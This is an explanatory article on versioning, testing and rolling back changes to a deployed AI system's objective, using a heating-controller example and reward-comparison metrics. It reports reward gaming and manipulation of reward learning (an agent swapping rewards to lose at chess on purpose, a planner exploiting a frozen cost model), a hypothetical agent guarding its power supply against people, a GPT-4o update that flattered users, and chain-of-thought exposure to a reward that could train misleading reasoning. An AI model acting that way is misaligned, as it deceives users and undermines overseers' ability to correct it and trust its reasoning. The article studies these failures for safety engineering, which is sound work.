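# Versioned updates to a deployed AI system's objective: testing, release and rollback

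## What an objective update is, and why treat it as a release

An AI system's objective is everything that determines how its behaviour is scored. It includes the reward terms (or cost terms, which are rewards with the sign reversed), the weights that set their relative importance, any learned models that supply part of the score, and the rules that filter or label the data used to train those models. An objective update is a change to any of these in a system already in use. Operators may make one because, for example, a term turns out to reward something nobody intended or the law imposes a new limit. Even changing one number in a configuration file can affect behaviour in ways that are hard to foresee.

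An office building's heating controller can illustrate the parts of such a system. Every fifteen minutes it reads the room temperatures and the weather forecast and sets the valves. The policy is the part that turns readings into valve settings. The reward is a number that scores each setting, here a penalty for energy use plus a penalty for discomfort. No meter measures discomfort, so the operator collects ratings from the people who work in the building and trains a reward model on them to predict how they would rate a room at a given temperature and hour. Heating on Sunday night may prevent complaints on Monday morning, so the system also needs a critic, a learned estimate of the reward or cost that will follow from the present state. A world model predicts what an action will lead to, such as the temperature of the east rooms an hour after their valves open. LeCun and Manyika (2026),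 in *Learning Abstractions*, describe the general form, in which the model predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action.

The reward model is part of the objective because its predictions are part of the score. The policy and the critic are separate from the objective, but an update to it can leave both mismatched with the new version.

### When a new objective takes effect

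Suppose the controller has two settings for a cold room. The low setting uses 2 units of energy and leaves 3 units of discomfort, and the high setting uses 5 and leaves 1. The controller chooses the setting with the lower penalty, which is energy plus w times discomfort. When w is 1, the penalty is 5 for the low setting and 6 for the high one, so the controller chooses the low setting. The operator then raises w to 2. The penalties become 8 and 7, so the room should get warmer. How soon it does depends on the system's design.

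One design is a planner, which minimises the cost while running. It uses the world model to predict the outcome of each candidate sequence of actions, adds up the cost along the way and carries out the sequence with the lowest total. Control engineers call this model-predictive control. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, describe a version with a learned world model. They distinguish it from reinforcement learning by its known cost function, which lets the system calculate the cost of an action without taking it. In such a planner the new w takes effect immediately, and the valves open further at the next fifteen-minute mark.

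The other design is a policy trained by reinforcement learning. During training, the system tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its parameters to make well-rewarded actions more probable. After training, the policy maps readings to valve settings without computing any reward, so raising w in the reward function won't make the building warmer unless the policy is trained further. Language models tuned on human ratings are also policies of this kind. LeCun and Manyika explain that people rate the model's outputs, and training adjusts its parameters to give the good ones a higher score.

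Many systems fall somewhere in between. Some language-model systems generate many candidate answers and use a separate network to rate them and pick the best. Replacing the rating network changes the picks immediately, but only among the candidates that the old training makes likely. A planner can also contain older objectives. Slides by LeCun (2022) show a policy that learns from the planner's best actions and then either acts alone or gives the planner its starting point. Such a policy reflects the cost the planner was minimising when it produced those examples. The critic is also out of date after an update, because it learned to predict future costs under the old weights. If a planner relies on the critic for everything beyond the next few hours, it will add this afternoon's cost under the new weights to an estimate of tomorrow's cost under the old ones.

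What an operator needs to test, and when, depends on whether the system is a planner or a trained policy. A planner acts on an edited objective immediately, so the operator must test the edit before it goes live. A trained policy changes only through further training, and the operator can learn little from the edit alone, so the operator needs to test the policy that training produces.

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University, prefers planners for safety as well as efficiency. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he argued that almost no current "agentic" systems can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that acting without such predictions might be dangerous. He has a stake in the question, as executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs and a long-standing advocate of planners. Whether or not he is right about current agents, the operators of a system that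 does predict outcomes can score those predictions under a new objective before the system acts on them.

### Freezing the objective

An operator whose system keeps learning has to decide whether its objective should change too. The simplest policy is to fix the objective permanently, and LeCun has proposed this for the core of an agent's cost module. In the architecture that Dawid and LeCun summarise, this module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and computes immediate discomfort, by analogy with pain or hunger. The critic is trainable and predicts future values of the intrinsic cost, and changes in it represent the influence of culture, norms and other people. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints among the things the intrinsic cost would register. The agent can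 therefore learn what leads to discomfort without changing what counts as discomfort.

In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun argues that the intrinsic cost, the standard by which the system scores itself, must be closed to learning and outside modification to prevent behavioural collapse or "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Byrnes reproduces the passage in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

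The proposal keeps only part of the objective fixed. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) divides the objective into a task objective, which measures distance from the current goal, and guardrail objectives, which are immutable terms meant to ensure safety at every step of a plan. The 2022 paper also allows another module, the configurator, to modulate the intrinsic cost so that the system behaves differently at different times. If modulation means re-weighting the terms, the objective in effect changes without anyone reviewing it.

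Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that nobody knows what to write into the hard-wired part. He also worries about several of the terms LeCun suggests. For example, an agent whose cost rises as its battery runs down has a reason to secure its power supply against people who might decline to recharge it. Byrnes sketches a plausible way to implement the sociable terms, in which people label video frames for joy, praise and pain, and engineers train a model on the labels, freeze its weights and put it into the intrinsic cost. A capable planner searching for low cost would then, in effect, search for inputs on which the frozen model errs, so making the function immutable wouldn't stop the planner from exploiting it. Byrnes imagines an AI that edits films until some odd texture drives the score up. The heating controller could similarly use a radiator directly below the only thermometer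 to get the right reading without heating the rest of the building.

Both men are arguing about a design on paper. The 2022 proposal contains no pseudocode for the intrinsic cost, and the failures Byrnes describes are thought experiments. His objection still applies to any frozen objective that contains a mistake, since freezing preserves the mistake. A fixed cost computed from a world model's internal variables can also change in meaning as those variables change.

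### Learning the objective online

The opposite approach is to let the system learn its objective while it acts. This allows quick correction. When the system finds a behaviour that scores well but serves nobody, a person can mark it down, and the learned reward shifts accordingly. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes the danger that the system can then optimise the person's feedback, so that influencing which reward it will have to maximise becomes part of the problem of maximising reward.

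"Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" defines two properties that a safe learning process might have. A process is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy cannot change the expected value of the reward function it ends up with. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but cannot affect it. Formally, P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), where R is a reward function, h is a history of actions and observations, and μ ranges over possible environments. The agent's behaviour then affects the probability of R only by providing evidence about μ, so learning the reward becomes ordinary updating on evidence.

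Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a reward function. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor gives 1. If the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals an answer that was already fixed, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is certain to answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because a reward-maximising child can ask the mother and get 10 without learning anything. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. The child can still influence this process, since the choice of parent determines the answer whenever the parents disagree, but cannot make "banker" more likely on average.

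Their chess example shows why that gap matters. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent normally receives a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when the other side wins instead. The probability of getting the "white wins" reward is one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

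Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, and that the converse holds, in expectation, when the set of possible environments is large enough. They also give a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable, so their results do not rule out online learning, but they do raise the standard of proof. The definitions assume a known prior over environments and an agent that knows how its actions affect the reward. An operator who retrains a heating controller every night on that day's ratings has no such prior, and may not notice that the controller earns better ratings by warming the rooms whose occupants answer surveys.

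### Changing the objective by release

A middle course between these is to keep the objective fixed while the system is in use and have people change it at intervals. Each change is an objective release, which is numbered, reviewed and deployed as a single unit. Between releases, the system may keep learning about the world, but not about what it should be scored on.

A commenter replying to Byrnes reached a similar position by treating LeCun's "immutable" as a matter of degree. In this reading, an immutable module is one that learns very slowly, at the pace at which engineers train and select successive models, so calling the intrinsic cost immutable means that people should revise it slowly and under governance. The commenter would also keep the higher levels of the world model fixed within a version so that critics, interpretability tools and human understanding could keep up, and suspected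 that even a new version every six months might be too fast. This reading of LeCun is strained, since his text excludes outside modification as well as learning, but the proposal doesn't depend on it. Slow, governed revision would let people correct mistakes that freezing the objective would preserve, without letting the system's own experience change the objective.

Treating objective updates as releases only partly solves the manipulation problem. Nothing the policy does can change the objective during a release, but it can still influence the next one, because the ratings and logs behind version 8 come from people who have been using a system with version 7. Releases make that influence take effect all at once, on a known date, so someone has a chance to examine it first.

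Software teams already have terms for releasing changes this way. The incumbent is the version in use, and the candidate is its proposed replacement. A regression test reruns cases that worked before a change to see whether they still work. A gate is a rule that blocks a candidate from deployment until it meets stated conditions, such as passing every regression test. A canary release exposes the candidate to a small share of real use before the rest. A rollback returns the system to an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update made its GPT-4o model flatter users.

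For the heating controller, the operator might replay last winter's fifty coldest mornings under the new weight and block the release if any room that used to reach 19 degrees by nine o'clock no longer does. If the update passes, the operator might try it in two of the forty buildings and keep the old version ready.

Objectives fit this scheme less neatly than code does. In the worked example, the cost of the best available setting rises from 5 to 7 when w goes from 1 to 2, but only because the scale has changed. An operator who compares the two totals will wrongly conclude that the system has got worse. A regression test on ordinary software also assumes that the right answers stay the same across versions, whereas a new objective is meant to change some of them. This raises the question of how much existing practice can help anyone who adopts releases. Machine-learning operations, the discipline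 of deploying and maintaining learned models, already has tools for versioning, testing and monitoring, but most of them were designed for changes to models and data.

Even a well-run gate may miss misalignment that builds up over many releases. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, states this worry in general form as the "Alignment Drift Hypothesis". The hypothesis is that repeated modification will usually make an aligned system (one that acts as its developers intend) misaligned, even if people select each modification for alignment, so long as they select by fixed and unreliable metrics. The post does not claim that this always happens. If it happens even sometimes, a long series of releases could pass every test and still produce a system that nobody would have approved as a single update.

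## What to record in each version of the objective

The heating controller in the previous section chose the low valve setting when w was 1 and the high one when w was 2, although the program that adds energy to w times discomfort was the same. An operator who versions only that program would give both objectives the same number, and an engineer investigating a complaint about an overheated room would find no change that could explain it. To know later what a system was scored on, the operator has to record the code for each component, the weights, the reward-model checkpoints, the score normalisation, the rules that discard or relabel data, the encoder, the grader prompts and the critic together as one version.

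### The parts of a release

The record should include the exact version of each component's code, because a term's name can misdescribe what the code computes. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, a study of software releases for simulated robot arms, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) found that a safety check in their own system, called a force limit, never read a contact force. It multiplied the size of the commanded movement by 15 and compared the result with a limit in newtons. An earlier step had already capped the robot's speed, so the check was in effect a second speed limit. This check filtered actions rather than scoring them, but a penalty term in an objective can have a misleading name too.

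Weights mean little without the normalisation, the step that puts raw scores on a common scale. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) gives the score that MovieLens, a film recommendation site, uses to order films. It is 0.9 times the rank of the predicted rating plus 0.1 times the rank of recent popularity, where both ranks run from 0 to 1. If an engineer kept the two weights but lost the ranking step, a film with a predicted 4.5 stars and 20 recent ratings would score 6.05, and a film with a predicted 2 stars and 200 recent ratings would score 21.8, so popularity would almost entirely determine the order.

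Losing or changing the normalisation can also cancel the effect of a release. With w at 2, the controller's penalties were 8 for the low setting and 7 for the high one. If someone halves the discomfort scores in the same week, the penalties become 5 and 6, and the controller goes back to the low setting even though the configuration file still has w at 2.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters at one point in training. If the configuration refers to "the latest" comfort model instead of a named checkpoint, the objective changes whenever someone retrains that model, without requiring anyone's approval. Keeping the training data does not fully replace keeping the checkpoint, because two training runs on the same data can end with different parameters.

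Data rules determine which mistakes can affect the reward. BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022, collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from its users. A classifier labelled conversations as adversarial or not, and only feedback that passed this filter went into the training data. If Meta had adjusted the classifier, the same votes would have produced a different training set even with the reward code unchanged. Discarding failures can be worse than mislabelling them, because the policy isn't penalized for a failure that never receives a score. The coding-software company Cursor had such a rule, which discarded invalid tool calls.

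The encoder turns raw readings into the internal variables that a learned reward takes as input, so retraining it can change what a frozen reward model measures. Grader prompts are the instructions for a language model that scores outputs. Adding one sentence to a prompt or changing the model behind it can shift thousands of scores, so the operator has to record the prompt, the model version and the sampling settings. The record should also include the critic, even though it is not part of the objective, because restoring old weights without the matching critic produces a planner that mixes two objectives.

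### An example record

The table shows an invented record for changing w from 1 to 2. In this example, a language model turns the occupants' written comments into ratings, so the controller has a grader prompt.

| Field | Release 8 |
|---|---|
| Replaces | Release 7 |
| Component code | Energy and discomfort terms, commit 4e1a9c (unchanged) |
| Weights | Energy 1; discomfort 2 (was 1) |
| Reward model | Comfort model, checkpoint 31 (unchanged) |
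| Normalisation | Raw discomfort divided by 10 (unchanged) |
| Data rules | Discard ratings from rooms that were empty for the past hour (unchanged) |
| Encoder | Checkpoint 12 (unchanged) |
| Grader | Prompt 5, with a fixed model version and settings (unchanged) |
| Critic | Critic 8, retrained with discomfort weight 2 |
| Inputs to the score | Room temperature, hour, energy use; never a room's survey response rate |
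| Reason | 140 complaints in December about cold rooms before ten o'clock |
| Expected changes | Cold rooms warm earlier; energy use rises by 6 to 10 per cent; morning complaints fall by a third |
| Expected to stay the same | No room above 23 degrees; empty buildings stay on the night setting |
| Approver | Head of building operations, after review by an engineer who did not write the change |
| Rollback target | Release 7 as a whole, with critic 7 |

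Before the release, the operator has to record the changes it expects. If energy use then rises by 25 per cent and the operator didn't predict that, the forecast was wrong, even if the complaints stop. Gilbert and colleagues recommend recording expectations in advance so that researchers can later check what the designers believed about their system.

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) proposes that researchers publish an "evidence card" that lists every reward component with its scale and timing, all hard and soft constraints, and the stakeholders who helped choose them. The card should also include at least one analysis that varies the important weights or time horizons. For the cold room, the low setting has a penalty of 2 + 3w and the high setting has a penalty of 5 + w, so the two tie when w is 1.5. A weight of 2 leaves some margin, but an operator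 who had chosen 1.6 would want to know that a slight recalibration of the comfort model could reverse the controller's choice.

Even a complete record shows only which version was in use at a given time. As Qin and colleagues point out, that doesn't establish that the version caused a change in behaviour, because measurement noise and the environment vary too. If release 8 goes live in the same week as a cold spell, the record alone isn't enough to separate their effects on the energy bill.

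### What existing tools store

Machine-learning teams already store most of these items, but rarely as one unit. Qin and colleagues write that a model registry, a catalogue of trained models, gives each model an identity, a version and a promotion stage, but only records promotion decisions made elsewhere. The registry in MLflow, a widely used open-source platform, numbers the versions of each model, links each version to the training run that produced it, and lets users attach descriptions, tags and aliases. MLflow can also keep numbered versions of prompts.

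A registry of this kind can hold the comfort model, the encoder, the critic and the grader prompt. Each is numbered separately, so the user has to record that comfort model 31, encoder 12, critic 8 and prompt 5 belong to the same release. Users can log the weights and normalisation constants as parameters of a training run, but a planner may be given new weights when there is no training run to log them under.

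Data-versioning tools can record the ratings and some of the rules that filter them. DVC, an open-source example, stores large data files outside Git, the usual system for tracking code. It then puts a small text file in Git with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data. If the user declares the filtering script as an input to a processing step, DVC records the script's hash as well. It can't record a rule that exists only in a labelling contractor's instructions or in a setting on someone else's server.

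TFX, Google's framework for production machine-learning pipelines, provides validation gates, versioned artefacts and safe rollback, according to Qin and colleagues. One component compares a candidate model with a baseline on metrics and thresholds that the user sets, and another deploys the candidate only if it passes. The user still has to decide which of those metrics a new objective is meant to change.

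All of these tools accept free text, so an operator could enter the reason, the expected changes and the approver in a description field, but none of the tools requires this by default. A practical remedy is a manifest, a single file in Git that records these three details and the exact version of every part. The release number then refers to the manifest, and the controller can be set not to start if the parts it has loaded don't match.

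### Reward Reports

The Reward Report is the most developed proposal for the human-readable part of the record. Gilbert and colleagues designed it to be updated as a system changes after deployment. It also covers systems that were not built with reinforcement learning but that operators retrain repeatedly.

A report has six sections. System details covers who runs the system and when a given reward function is in force. Optimisation intent covers the goal, the metrics included in the reward, those that people monitor but leave out of it, and known failures. The institutional interface covers the people affected and how they can contest a decision. Implementation describes how the designers built, scaled and measure the reward terms, and whether they reweight, filter or discard data. Evaluation covers tests before and after deployment. System maintenance sets a review schedule, lists events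 that should trigger an earlier review, and ends with a change log, which Gilbert and colleagues call the key difference from other machine-learning documentation.

A model card is a short document on a trained model's intended uses and measured performance. Gilbert and colleagues give three reasons why issuing a new one with each update would fall short. First, the effects of successive updates can interact, and one update can undo efforts to limit the harm from another. Second, model cards omit why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it and what evidence would change their minds. Third, a model can change behind an interface that looks the same to its users.

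BlenderBot 3's classifier for screening users depended on their feedback, on evaluations by paid workers and on other safety classifiers. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) therefore argues that a separate documentation card for each classifier would reveal little about why the whole system failed.

BlenderBot 3 is also the main worked example of a Reward Report, and it shows that an outsider may be unable to fill in much of one. Gilbert and colleagues compiled it from public documents and correspondence with Meta's team. They could describe the voting buttons and the safety classifiers, but found no published schedule for retraining and no account of how Meta would weigh users' votes against paid workers' labels. They left blank the field for how the parts of the reward are measured. In the change log, they report no updates to the chatbot as of January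 2023, so the example doesn't show how a Reward Report records changes, which is the feature that is supposed to set Reward Reports apart.

Their other examples come closer. The MovieLens report, which they reconstructed from the site's published history, contains a real change of objective. Before version 4.0, the site ranked films by predicted rating alone, without the popularity term. A hypothetical report describes a controller that advises automated cars near a motorway exit in Oakland, California. In April, officials notice that the controller behaves oddly around diesel vehicles. They add new metrics but leave the reward unchanged because accidents and complaints have not increased. By June, residents of a neighbouring city are complaining about diesel traffic on their streets. The officials review the log and conclude that the controller has been diverting diesel vehicles away from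 the exit. None of the log's six entries changes a reward term or a weight, so a history of the reward function alone would not have helped them.

The template is weak as a release record because it mostly requires descriptions, so an operator could complete it without giving the exact versions needed to rebuild the reward. Mehta and colleagues add that Reward Reports don't track performance on key metrics over time, and suggest combining them with standard benchmarks. Gilbert is an author of both papers, which gives the criticism some weight. Another problem is that no outside organisation appears to have published a Reward Report for a system it runs, although the project invites public contributions. Companies may keep similar records internally.

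### Stated intent and computed reward

Some developers publish versioned statements of how their systems should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document with dated versions and a change log, is the best-known example for language models. Including such a text in a release record gives reviewers something to compare behaviour with. However, the text is a statement of intent, and training uses a numerical reward. To produce that reward, people write instructions for raters or graders, collect and filter their judgements, fit a reward model and combine its output with other terms. Revising the text has no effect on the reward if nobody repeats those steps, and retraining the reward model can change the reward even when the text stays the same.

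Each step also replaces the stated aim with something easier to measure. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training models from human feedback, calls the result an objective mismatch. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, but then use it to produce a good policy. A reward model that is more accurate on its own test may not produce a better policy.

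Documentation can also describe a reward that nobody used. The design in Qin and colleagues' robot study gave a bonus for success and subtracted penalties for execution time and retries, each with its own weight. None of the three weights appear in the code, and training used the simulator's built-in task reward instead. Even if the researchers had carefully versioned their design document, they would have recorded the history of a formula that had no influence on the robot.

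Change logs on safety documents need the same caution. In the change log of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the entries for 11 June mostly correct labels, figures and spelling. These entries record changes to the document, and a reader can't infer from them whether the reward changed.

Anthropic also disclosed, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, that a technical error had exposed about 8 per cent of the model's chains of thought to the reward function, which should not have received them. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and people can read it for signs that the model intends to misbehave. If the reward depends on that text, training may teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not it reflects what the model will do.

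Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, without anyone noticing. A separate error had exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's reasoning, under 0.01 per cent of samples, mostly near the end of training. The effect on the models is uncertain. One contributor to the post guesses that other features of Anthropic's training did more to make the reasoning less informative, and Redwood acknowledges that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning in its safety case.

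A version number on the reward code would not have exposed the error, because correctly numbered code could still have received the wrong input. Redwood suggests that someone read 100 random samples of exactly what the reward function receives. If 8 per cent of samples are faulty, the chance that all 100 look clean is about 1 in 4,000, but if only 0.01 per cent are faulty, the audit has about a 1 per cent chance of finding the fault. Redwood, which is outside the company, estimates that noticing the larger error should have taken a few hours of work, and that building a fairly reliable process to prevent it should have taken a couple of person-weeks.

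Redwood also proposes a test that developers can automate. They take a finished episode, change only the chain of thought, and recompute the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the chain of thought is affecting it. The operator of the heating controller can check the inputs row of the release record the same way, by changing only a room's survey response rate and checking that the score doesn't change.

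## Comparing the old and new objective before training

A release record shows exactly what has changed in an objective, so the operator can work out much of what the change will make the system prefer before training a policy on the new objective.

Suppose a language model's objective combines a quality score, weighted 1 − w, with a user-approval score, weighted w, and someone asks the model for an opinion on a business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on quality and 0.4 on approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer's total is 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering one's is 0.6 + 0.3w, so they tie when w is 2/7, or about 0.29. The candid answer scores higher when w is 0.25 (0.700 to 0.675), and the flattering one scores higher when w is 0.3 (0.69 to 0.68).

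An operator who raises w from 0.25 to 0.3 therefore changes each answer's total by no more than 0.02 but reverses which answer is preferred. The operator can find this reversal with a calculator when there are only two answers, but thousands of prompts and learned reward components require software, and the operator has to decide what it should compare.

### Why raw scores mislead

A higher or lower score may reflect only a change of scale, as it did with the heating controller's totals. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the best policy. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that potential-based shaping does not change it either. This kind of shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. The potential Φ assigns a number to each state of the environment, and the discount factor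 γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In the heating controller, let a cold room have a potential of 0 and a warm room a potential of 10, with γ at 0.9. Warming the room earns an extra 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Every later step in the warm room earns an extra 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. After discounting, these deductions add up to 9 and cancel the initial gain, so over the long run shaping gives a policy that warms the room no advantage over one that leaves it cold. But an engineer reading the logs would see every later step in the warm room lose a point, and might conclude that the update penalises warmth.

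Ng and colleagues also proved that adding any term that isn't potential-based can change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. In a well-known failure from 1998, a learner that was rewarded for cycling towards a goal, but not penalised for cycling away, learned to ride in circles. Under potential-based shaping, penalties for cycling away would have cancelled out the rewards from each lap.

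The guarantee covers the best policy over the long run, which deployed systems often don't follow. A planner that looks only one step ahead counts the bonus of 9 but none of the later deductions, so shaping can change its choice unless the operator adjusts its critic to match. In reinforcement learning, Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping rewards produce the same updates as adding the potential to the learner's initial value estimates. A shaping change is therefore equivalent to starting with different estimates, and a training run that stops early may end with a different policy.

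### Distances that ignore scale and shaping

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed a distance between reward functions that ignores both scaling and shaping. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The calculation first puts each reward function R into a canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

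Here a is the action that led from s to s′, and E is an average over an action A and two states S and S′, all drawn at random and independently. The added terms cancel any potentials attached to s and s′. The calculation then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions, known as the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

D(R₁, R₂) = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

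Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, unrelated ones about 0.71, and opposite ones 1. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1. When a system gives one answer per prompt and there is no next state, the analogous correction is to subtract each prompt's average score from the scores of its answers. This matters for reward models that learn from choices between answers to the same prompt, because those choices don't show how scores for different prompts should compare.

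EPIC pairs states at random, so it evaluates rewards on transitions that could never happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward model has seen nothing like this in training, so its score is arbitrary. Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, uses a world model to choose next states that could plausibly follow:

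C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a predicted result of acting in s, and S″ a predicted result of acting in s′. The last term still combines predictions made from different states, so a few unrealistic transitions remain, but they are much closer to real ones. The correlation step is the same as in EPIC. However, DARD depends on the world model. If a driving model never predicts a collision and the data include none, DARD may treat two rewards as equivalent when they differ only in how they score collisions.

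Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out another harmless difference that EPIC and DARD fail to remove. Two rewards may divide their value differently among the possible outcomes of an action and still give the action the same average. STARC, or Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that ignores this as well as scaling and shaping. One canonical form in the family is

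C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is a possible next state and V is the discounted total that some fixed policy, even a random one, would collect from a state. After rescaling both canonical rewards to the same size, the calculation measures how far apart they are. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

These distances matter to an operator because they bound regret, the value lost under one reward by switching to a policy that scores higher under another. Skalse and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of the STARC distance. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case regret. The constants depend on the environment, and the proofs assume finitely many states and actions, so the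 theorem doesn't provide a threshold for accepting a new objective.

For EPIC, Gleave and colleagues prove only an upper bound on the loss, 16K‖R₁‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R₁‖ is the size of the reward function, and K grows when the coverage data under-represent the transitions that the optimal policies make. With γ at 0.95, the bound is 320‖R₁‖D even if K is 1. A distance of 0.1 would then allow a loss of 32‖R₁‖, although a policy that earned ‖R₁‖ at every step would have a discounted total of only 20‖R₁‖.

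### How well the distances predict policies

Since the guarantees are loose, the evidence for these distances is mainly experimental. Gleave and colleagues compared several rewards with the true reward in a simulated maze, using transitions from a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture of the two. They then trained policies on each reward and scored them under the true reward.

| Reward | EPIC distance, random policy | Expert policy | Mixture | True return after training |
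|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the three learned rewards, a smaller distance from the true reward went with a better policy. The researchers also designed a reward function, Mirage, to make the method fail. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind a wall, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. The expert almost never goes there, so its transitions show no difference between the two rewards, yet training on Mirage produces a terrible policy. An operator whose only data come from a well-behaved incumbent could miss a difference between the old and new objectives for the same reason.

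In another simulated task, in which a robot arm reaches for a target, Wulfe and colleagues found that a reward learned from preferences had a smaller EPIC distance from the true reward (0.165) than one learned from labels (0.182), although its policy earned only 33 points against 82. DARD ranked the two correctly, with distances of 0.064 and 0.050. In a task where an agent dodges bouncing balls, the preference-learned reward had a DARD distance of 0.110, yet its policy earned 10.8 points against 12.0 for the label-learned one. A DARD distance of 0.064 therefore went with a much worse policy in the reaching task, while 0.110 went with a slightly worse one in the dodging task, so a threshold that suits one system may be useless for the next.

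Wulfe's team also ran a test that resembles a weight update. They drew 128 random sets of weights for the arm's three reward components and trained a policy on each. Policies trained on reward functions a small distance from the true one generally had high returns. Some exceptions were training failures, in which a few reward functions close to the true one gave reward so rarely that the policy hadn't learned to obtain it by the end of the run.

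In tests on small random environments with 32 states, STARC's correlation with regret over 49,152 pairs of rewards was 0.856, against 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. On the robot arm, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples. On a scale where 2 means opposite, they got 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, whose true distance is 0, and 1.38 for a random reward. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly, but their absolute values meant little. An operator can allow for this by first estimating the distance between the incumbent reward and a shaped copy of it, and using the result as the baseline for "no change".

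*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines systems in which a language model writes reward code, trains a policy on it and revises the code. On ten robot-manipulation tasks, the best rewards had average EPIC distances of 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's own reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Among these sensible rewards, however, distance had almost no relation to the benchmark score, with pooled rank correlations of −0.08 on the manipulation tasks and +0.08 on four simulated movement tasks. Broader data might have given a stronger relation, because all the transitions came from a competent policy, the kind of coverage that failed to expose Mirage. Taken with the earlier experiments, the result suggests that a distance can separate a broken reward from a reasonable one but may not help in choosing between two reasonable ones, which is the choice in most objective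 releases.

### Checking a retrained reward against the deployed one

The appendix to Wulfe and colleagues' paper describes how to use the distance between two rewards when releasing an update. An operator has deployed a learned reward that works well and wants to retrain it regularly on new data without changing it too much. The operator trains the new reward on all the data collected so far, then measures its distance from the old one on the old reward's validation set. A small distance supports deploying the new reward, while a large one means that someone carefully inspects the cases where the rewards differ before proceeding. The researchers call this only part of a validation procedure and give no threshold.

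The operator can estimate a threshold by retraining the old reward several times on its original data with different random seeds. The distances between those copies show how much variation retraining alone causes. If the release is supposed to change the objective, a distance between the old and new rewards no larger than this variation may mean that the release has had no effect. Repeating the comparison on new data also makes sense, because the old validation set may not include whatever prompted the retraining.

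*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses EPIC to compare vision-language reward models before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned versions were closer to the true reward in every environment. Most operators don't have a true reward to compare with, only the deployed one, so they can measure how much the new version differs from the old but not whether it is better.

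As with freezing, staying close to a flawed reference preserves the flaw. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a small human study in which 9 of 67 learned policies for a simulated humanoid earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling. The two raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. The researchers then scripted a policy that hops along facing backwards, and it earned a comparable reward.

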